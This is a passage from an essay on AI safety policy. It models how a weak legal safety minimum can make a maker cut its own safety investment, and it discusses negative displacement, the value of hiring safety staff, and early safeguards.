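Without regulation, each does best by adding 0.25, so the final product has a safety level of 0.5 and each company earns about 0.19.

Now suppose a law requires specialists to reach a safety level of at least 0.4, which the product already exceeds. If the maker adds nothing, the specialist must add the whole 0.4 itself. The specialist still earns 0.04, so it stays in business, and the maker earns 0.20 without spending anything. The maker therefore stops investing in safety, and the product's safety level drops from 0.5 to 0.4.

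| Rule | Maker adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Maker earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Maker must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The law made the specialist add 0.15 more, and the maker responded by adding 0.25 less. The displaced share is 167%, so the law makes the product less safe. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. Below that range, the maker does better by carrying on as before, and above it, the product can't end up less safe than it was without the law.

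The same paper proves that, with costs of this form, there is always some weak minimum on the specialist that backfires, unless one company takes all the revenue. A government could easily choose such a minimum by writing current practice into law and then softening it slightly to win the industry's support.

Stronger rules for both companies can make the product safer and leave both better off, as the table's last row shows. The companies couldn't achieve this by informal agreement. If the maker raised safety to 0.5 by itself, the specialist would earn most by adding only 0.25. The maker would then earn 0.125, less than it earned without any agreement. Under a law, each company can count on the other to do its part, so both may have reason to support it.

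The model gives a good reason to check who else was already providing the safety that a law demands, and whether they would stop. It doesn't show that a weak law on frontier developers would make catastrophe more likely, because it is about safety that customers will pay for and leaves out rival makers and catastrophes that harm outsiders.

### When others do more in response

Displacement can also be negative. If one developer adds 10 units of effort and a rival responds by adding 4, *d* is −40% and the net effect is 14 units. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators could work this way, if OpenAI keeps it.

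The standard argument for displacement also treats all safety staff as interchangeable. Suppose a company will fill a safety job no matter who applies. A typical hire would find 10 serious faults a year, while someone who worries about catastrophe would find 14, including some that customers would never notice. Hiring the second person would mean finding 4 more faults a year, or 29% of the faults they find, whereas the standard argument implies no gain. According to the forum post, it does matter who does the job, because staff who only want good test results may cover up problems instead of fixing them.

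Staff who worry about AI risk can influence the colleagues who build the models, and a company that employs them may take troubling model behaviour more seriously. Critics argue that respected safety teams make a company look safer than it is, which helps it avoid regulation. That would be a serious problem if investors and regulators paid close attention to the quality of safety teams, but they probably can't judge it well. Teams that measure dangerous capabilities may even make outsiders more worried.

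An outsider's safety work has some value even if the developer would eventually have done all of it. If the outsider's safeguard arrives eight months sooner and reduces the risk by 0.1 points in each of those months, it prevents 0.8 points of risk. The benefit is larger if the developer would have waited until after an accident.

Early work can also create a standard. Regulators find it easier to require a safeguard that already exists, and employees can point to it when they ask their company to do better. Without a requirement, careful developers who adopt the safeguard may slow down and fall behind careless ones who ignore it. That is a reason to make safeguards less burdensome and to support rules that apply to everyone, but it is a weak argument against developing safeguards, because a government that later wants to require one will need somebody to have built it.
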